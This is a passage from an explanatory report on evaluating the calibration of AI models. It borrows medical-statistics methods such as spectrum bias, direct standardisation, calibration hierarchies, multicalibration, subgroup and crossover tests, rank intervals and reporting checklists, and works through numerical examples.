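The institute acknowledged in its announcement that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison on shared questions. The Metaculus results also show near parity, and they are more direct evidence because bots and professionals answered the same questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers should now find out how well this success carries over to other types of question, such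 as conditional forecasts.

AI evaluators face the same problem when they compare a new model's score with an older model's score on an earlier version of a test. They can usually rerun the older model on the current questions cheaply, so they have less reason than the institute to rely on an adjustment.

### Questions that never resolve

If a forecasting benchmark waits a long time for outcomes, its early results depend on the questions that resolve quickly. To try to avoid this, ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast, then replaced that forecast with the actual outcome once it was known, according to a ForecastBench presentation (2025).

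Scoring models against the crowd's forecast would reward agreement with the crowd if it permanently replaced scoring against outcomes. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, the crowd forecasts 60%, and one model correctly forecasts 90%. Measured by squared error against the crowd, that model scores 0.09 and a model that copies the crowd scores a perfect zero. Scoring against the outcome reverses the ranking, with an expected Brier score of 0.09 for the first model and 0.18 for the copier.

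When a contested question never resolves, an evaluator can still test predictions about related events whose outcomes will be known. For example, the evaluator can ask a model for the probability that a named medical panel will recommend a treatment by a certain date, then score the answer against the panel's decision. This measures how well the model predicts the panel, which may differ from how well it judges the treatment.

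## Which reporting practices of medicine carry over?

Medical researchers test a diagnostic method or a risk model on one group of patients, and doctors then use it on others. Its performance can change with the mix of patients, or *case mix*, much as an AI model's calibration changes with the mix of questions. Medical researchers have methods for adjusting for case mix, checking claims about subgroups and reporting the results. Most of these methods assume a population that researchers can define and sample, which few AI tests have.

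### The same test on different patients

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the invented example of a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infections in patients with coughs and colds, and finds two reports on it. One compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The other tested the general population.

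| | Hospital clinics | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people who test positive | 97% | 72% |
| Uninfected people who test negative | 97% | 92% |
| Chance that a positive result is right, if 10% of patients are infected | 78% | 50% |

The test does better in the hospital because almost everyone there is either clearly infected or clearly not. Most tests go wrong on borderline cases. If diabetes means a fasting glucose of 7.0 or more, a small measurement error won't matter for someone at 4 or 12, but it could change the result for someone at 6.9. In a simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, 20% of people were ill in both scenarios, but the test detected 85% of them when many people were near the threshold and 98% when few were.

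Hard and contested questions in an AI test correspond to borderline cases in a medical test. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021), a study of Covid antibody tests, deliberately removed 241 borderline blood samples and kept the 615 clear-cut ones to demonstrate spectrum bias. An evaluator who drops every question on which the reviewers disagree is making the same kind of selection. But a borderline patient still has the disease or doesn't, whereas a contested question may have no settled answer.

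STARD, a guideline for studies of medical diagnostic tests, recommends reporting how severe the patients' disease was and how accuracy varied between subgroups. AI evaluators can similarly report how difficult their questions were and how much experts agreed on the answers.

Saying whom the result applies to is harder. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that "the proportion of people with a disease who test positive" has no definite value until someone names the people. The expected calibration error (ECE) of an AI model also has no definite value until someone names the questions. A medical researcher can name a group such as "adults who see a family doctor about a cough". For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the description would be something like "expert questions that leading models failed in 2024", which doesn't correspond to anyone's use of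 AI.

### Direct standardisation

Epidemiologists often need to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions. In an example from the University of Pittsburgh's *Standard Population by Age and Age-Specific Death Rates*, community A has 35.6 deaths a year per 1,000 people and community B has 17.4. But 40% of the people in A are over 64, compared with 15% in B.

| Age | People in A | Deaths per 1,000 in A | People in B | Deaths per 1,000 in B | People in both |
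|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1,000 | 15 | 5,000 | 20 | 6,000 |
| 1–14 | 3,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 23,000 |
| 15–34 | 6,000 | 1 | 35,000 | 1 | 41,000 |
| 35–54 | 13,000 | 4 | 17,000 | 5 | 30,000 |
| 55–64 | 7,000 | 15 | 8,000 | 20 | 15,000 |
| Over 64 | 20,000 | 80 | 15,000 | 90 | 35,000 |

*Direct standardisation* applies each community's death rates to one standard population, here the two communities combined. At A's rates, there would be 2,800 deaths among the 35,000 people over 64, and at B's rates 3,150. Across all age groups, the totals are 3,299 deaths at A's rates and 3,772.5 at B's. Dividing by the 150,000 people gives 22.0 deaths per 1,000 for A and 25.2 for B, so the order reverses.

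The same steps work for AI models. Suppose two developers each publish a Brier score from their own test. Model A's test is 70% easy, 20% hard and 10% contested, and Model B's is 30% easy, 40% hard and 30% contested. One buyer, a tutoring company, expects 80% easy, 15% hard and 5% contested questions. Another, a policy institute, expects 20% easy, 30% hard and 50% contested questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
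|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Contested questions | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Developer's own test | 0.105 | 0.168 |
| Tutoring company's mix | 0.085 | 0.103 |
| Policy institute's mix | 0.220 | 0.190 |

For the policy institute, Model A's score is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.220. Model A suits the tutoring company and Model B the institute, although the published scores make Model A look far better for everyone.

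Readers can do this themselves if a leaderboard publishes its score for each stratum. If it also publishes a standardised overall score, it should state the weights and keep them fixed. The US National Center for Health Statistics used the 1940 population as its standard until it switched to the 2000 population, starting with deaths in 1999. It warned that changing the standard can alter the gap between two groups, and that rates are comparable only if they use the same standard.

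Several things carry over less well. A census shows how many people are over 64, but nobody has a census of the questions people ask AI models. The companies that run the models have logs of their own users' questions, and a buyer can sample its own, but someone still has to sort them into strata. Strata may also differ between tests, since one developer's "hard" questions may be much harder than another's, whereas age means the same thing in both communities. The method is exact for the Brier score, but for ECE it usually gives a higher figure than the pooled calculation because of the cancellation effect.

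Reweighting can also magnify noise. Suppose Model A's test had 200 questions, so only 20 were contested. If the squared errors on those 20 have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.3/√20 = 0.067. The policy institute gives these questions half the total weight, so they alone give Model A's total score a standard error of about 0.034, which is larger than Model B's lead of 0.030.

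### Four levels of calibration

Doctors use risk models to decide whom to treat, so a badly calibrated model can do harm even if it ranks patients well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of heart-disease risk on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110.

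How well calibrated does a model need to be? Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What a risk model must achieve | The same for an AI model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the event | Mean confidence equals accuracy |
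| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | Confidence is neither too spread out nor too bunched |
| Moderate | Of patients with a predicted risk of 25%, a quarter have the event | Of answers given at 80%, 80% are right |
| Strong | Predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics | Confidence is right for every kind of question |

To check weak calibration, a researcher fits a line on the log-odds scale, where p is the prediction:

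log-odds of the event = α + β · log(p / (1 − p))

The slope β should be 1. Suppose a model predicts 10% for half the cases and 90% for the other half, but the event happens in 30% of the first half and 70% of the second. Its average prediction is correct, so it has mean calibration, but its slope is only 0.39 because its predictions are too extreme. The researcher then finds the *calibration intercept* α by refitting the line with the slope fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. When researchers tested a model of coronary artery disease on patients in Innsbruck, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its estimates were both too high and too extreme.

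A model can be weakly calibrated, meaning that its calibration intercept and slope are perfect, and still predict some risks wrongly. In one simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the model used the marker itself. Its intercept and slope were perfect on the data used to build it, yet its predictions were wrong over parts of the range.

People usually mean moderate calibration when they say "calibration", and ECE measures departures from it. A moderately calibrated model can still have large calibration errors within groups of questions. The invented model that always stated 80%, and was right on 90% of easy questions and 70% of contested ones, is moderately but not strongly calibrated on an equal mix of the two.

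Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. It requires correct coefficients and an equation of exactly the right form, including every curve and every interaction between characteristics. Only an infinitely large data set would guarantee correct coefficients, and measurement errors can distort them too. Researchers usually can't check strong calibration either. Four characteristics with three possible values each make 81 combinations, so in a sample of 100 patients, many combinations have one patient or none. In the simulations, the results for each combination still differed from the predictions with 10,000 patients, and matched them almost perfectly only with 10 million. An AI model's input is the whole text of a question, so nearly every question is a unique combination.

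They recommend aiming for moderate calibration, and prove that it keeps a model from doing harm on average. Their measure is *net benefit*, which uses the risk *t* at which a doctor would be equally happy to treat or not:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) · t / (1 − t)

At a treatment threshold of 20%, the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of four unnecessary ones. A moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

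This proof carries over to AI answers, but only for the mix of questions on which the model is calibrated. Suppose a user accepts answers with at least 75% confidence, which implies that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The user then accepts every answer from the model that always states 80%. The net benefit is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on the equal mix, but 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 for a lawyer who asks only contested questions, which is worse than never using the model.

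The advice on sample size also transfers directly. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. For an AI model, wrong answers are usually the scarce cases. A model that is right 95% of the time would need 4,000 questions to produce 200 wrong answers. In Burleigh's study of maths marking at Khan Academy, each model made only about 85 mistakes on the cases that split the experts, too few even for the intercept and slope.

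### Calibration within groups

Computer scientists have developed a standard between moderate and strong, called *multicalibration*, in a 2018 paper by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Someone lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, and the predictions must then be calibrated within every one of them. For an AI model's confidence, with a tolerance α, the condition for each group g and confidence level v is roughly:

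|P(right, given confidence v and group g) − v| ≤ α

The definition makes allowances for very small groups, where nobody could check this.

A simple program can achieve it by finding a group and confidence level where the gap is too large, moving those confidences to the observed accuracy, and repeating until no large gap remains. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it affects multiplied by the square of the gap. Since the score can't go below zero, the procedure must eventually stop. The model that always states 80% has a gap of 0.10 on each half of the test, so two corrections lower its Brier score by 2 × 0.5 × 0.01, from 0.16 to 0.15.

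Language models need a similar practice because their calibration varies between groups of users. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, which its developer trained mostly on English, was calibrated only in English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. The models' intermediate layers gave better confidence estimates than the last layer, and one of the paper's methods chooses the layers separately for each language.

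A user's language is easy to detect, but other useful groups aren't labeled. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) forms groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. An evaluator could similarly have a model guess whether each question is contested, though the accuracy of those guesses would limit the correction.

Multicalibrating two models before ranking them removes a crossover in ECE instead of measuring it. If both models are calibrated on easy questions and on contested ones, neither leads on calibration in either stratum, and any difference in their Brier scores comes from accuracy and discrimination. As with ordinary recalibration, this comparison suits a company that will make the same correction itself. Multicalibration needs many more labelled answers, though, because with 20 separate groups and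 ten confidence levels in each, there are 200 gaps between confidence and accuracy to estimate.

### Rules for subgroup claims

Medical statisticians distrust claims that a treatment works only in certain patients. In a large trial of heart-attack treatments published in 1988, aspirin clearly saved lives overall but seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra. The researchers included star signs to show that if people look at enough subgroups, some will show false effects by chance.

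The usual advice in medicine is to examine few subgroups and name them before seeing the results. If a treatment does nothing, testing ten independent subgroups at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one "significant" effect (1 − 0.95¹⁰). AI leaderboards allow more comparisons, and so more false positives. Confidence Bench has 15 models, or 105 pairs, and comparing each pair in four question categories makes 420 comparisons. If the models were all equally good, about 21 of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

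A researcher who needs many comparisons can require stronger evidence for each by using the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* used this correction when checking a model's weak and moderate calibration in a large healthcare system by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and payor.

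Another rule is not to compare two subgroups by testing each one separately for significance. Suppose Model A beats Model B by 0.04 on both easy and contested questions, but the standard error is 0.015 on the easy questions and 0.030 on the contested ones, because there are fewer contested questions. The lead is significant on easy questions (0.04/0.015 = 2.7) but not on contested ones (0.04/0.030 = 1.3). An evaluator who tests each group separately might report that Model A is better calibrated only on easy questions, even though its measured lead is the same on both.

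An *interaction test* avoids this by testing the difference between the leads:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are Model A's leads in the two strata, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. In this example z is zero, so there is no evidence that the lead depends on the kind of question.

All of these rules apply to AI evaluation. Naming strata in advance is harder to enforce, since anyone can download a public benchmark with hundreds of subject labels and search for a subject with favourable results. But checking a surprising result is much easier, because an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and run both models again, whereas a medical researcher may need years and another trial.

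### Testing for a crossover

An interaction test shows whether one model's lead over another differs between easy and contested questions, but not whether the ranking reverses. In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for such reversals. They call an interaction *qualitative* or *crossover* when a treatment helps some patients and harms others, and *non-crossover* when only the size of the effect varies. Non-crossover interactions usually matter less, because every patient should still get the same treatment.

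The test squares each lead after dividing it by its standard error. It then adds up the squares for the strata where Model A leads, and separately those where Model B leads:

Q_A = Σ (dᵢ / sᵢ)², over strata where Model A leads

Q_B = Σ (dᵢ / sᵢ)², over strata where Model B leads

The test statistic, Q, is the smaller of the two sums. If one model leads everywhere, Q is zero. Q is large only when there is good evidence that each model leads somewhere. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistical software SAS, gives a formula for the p-value that combines chi-square and binomial probabilities. With two strata, the p-value is half the chance that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q, so the result is significant at the 5% level if Q is above 2.71. For that, the weaker of the two leads must be at least 1.645 standard errors.

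Suppose Model A leads by 0.05 on easy questions, with a standard error of 0.01, and Model B leads by 0.04 on contested ones, with a standard error of 0.03. The interaction test gives z = 0.09/0.032 = 2.8, which is strong evidence that the lead depends on the kind of question. But Q is the smaller of Q_A = 25 and Q_B = 1.78, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Model A's advantage clearly shrinks on contested questions, but the data don't establish that Model B overtakes it.

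The same test can check the ranking changes in Burleigh's data, using the rough standard errors implied by the published averages. For Gemini's lead on unanimous cases, the table uses the larger standard error that would result if Gemini's and GPT nano's mistakes overlapped as much as possible.

| Pair | Lead in ECE, unanimous cases | Lead in ECE, split cases | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
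| Gemini and GPT nano | Gemini by 0.028 (standard error 0.013) | GPT nano by 0.194 (0.048) | 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Haiku and GPT nano | Haiku by 0.043 (0.01) | GPT nano by 0.029 (0.048) | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The crossover between Gemini and GPT nano is statistically significant, but only barely after a Bonferroni correction for the three possible pairs (3 × 0.016 = 0.048). It might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for students whose conversations supplied two decisions each. The crossover between Haiku and GPT nano may well be due to chance.

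AI evaluators have an advantage over most medical trials because two models can answer the same questions, whereas each patient usually gets only one treatment. The standard errors can therefore come from a paired bootstrap. SAS's version of the method computes them from a table of counts for each stratum, as for separate groups of patients, so its standard errors would be wrong for paired data.

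The test assumes there is no crossover until the data show one. That makes sense for treatments that seldom help one patient and harm another, but it transfers less well to calibration, where the hard-easy effect gives a reason to expect crossovers. An evaluator shouldn't read a p-value of 0.09 as evidence that the order is stable. In the invented example, the test would need three and a half times as many contested questions to have about an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 0.04 on them.

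### League tables

British governments began publishing league tables of schools and hospitals in the 1990s. The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned in 1996 that such tables can mislead even when they are adjusted for differences in pupils or patients, because no adjustment is complete and the ranks are very uncertain. They recommended showing an interval around each rank.

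Marshall and Spiegelhalter concluded in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that institutional ranks are extremely unreliable and that small clinics can get undeserved credit or blame. In *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units*, the ranks of nine hospital units had wide, overlapping intervals and changed substantially over six years.

An evaluator can bootstrap an interval for an AI model's rank by resampling the questions many times, ranking all the models on each resample, and taking the middle 95% of that model's ranks. If ten models were equally good, each would be equally likely to finish anywhere from first to tenth, so every interval would cover nearly all ten ranks. One model would still rank first, but it would have only a one in ten chance of doing so again on a new set of questions.

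Reporting margins of error could matter a lot for Confidence Bench, which has 200 questions. A plausible standard deviation for the difference between two models' squared errors across questions is 0.25, which would make the 95% margin on the difference in their Brier scores about 0.035. The top six of the benchmark's fifteen models are within that distance of first place.

The worst problem with hospital rankings is that some hospitals treat sicker patients, so the rankings have to adjust for the difference. AI leaderboards avoid this because evaluators can give every model the same questions. Evaluators can also narrow the uncertainty intervals by adding questions, whereas a small clinic can't treat more patients just to improve its statistics. But the intervals only account for chance in which questions were drawn, not for a change in the mix of easy and contested questions.

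### What the checklists ask for

Many medical journals ask researchers to follow a checklist when they report a study. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, provide one for models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health, with 27 main items. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted it for language models in healthcare, with 19 main items. On calibration and subgroups, the newer checklist asks for less:

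| | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Gives it as an example of a performance measure to specify | Doesn't mention it |
| Results for subgroups | Asks for them, with confidence intervals, for key subgroups | Asks only for a discussion of fairness |
| Recalibration | Asks for any that was done, overall or for particular groups | Asks for the results of any update to the model |
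| Number of cases | Asks for a justification | Asks for the number when a study uses patient data |
| Agreement between annotators | Doesn't ask for it | Asks for it |

The difference arises because a risk model always produces a probability, while a language model may be summarising notes or drafting letters, where calibration doesn't apply. But TRIPOD-LLM also covers diagnosis and forecasting, where calibration does apply. The checklist already has separate items for different tasks, so its editors could add one on calibration for those two. Gallifant and colleagues designed it as a living document, with an expert panel meeting every three months to consider changes.

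Reporting how much annotators agreed is useful well beyond medicine. When a benchmark includes this for each question, readers can separate the clear questions from those that divided the experts.

A checklist helps only if researchers follow it, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that few addressed fairness or bias. Many also left out details of their prompts, and prompts can affect a model's stated confidence. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) found that only one of eight studies mentioned TRIPOD-LLM and none published its full prompts. Some of these studies may have begun before the checklist existed, so the figures are better evidence of current habits than of whether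 the checklist works. They also don't show how often researchers report calibration by subgroup.

The most demanding recommendation in TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, is that researchers evaluate a model on data that represent the people on whom doctors will use it, and describe that population. The hospital that tested models on a random sample of its staff's questions would meet this standard. The makers of a general benchmark usually can't, because they have no particular users in mind, but they can say where the questions came from, which ones they discarded and why.
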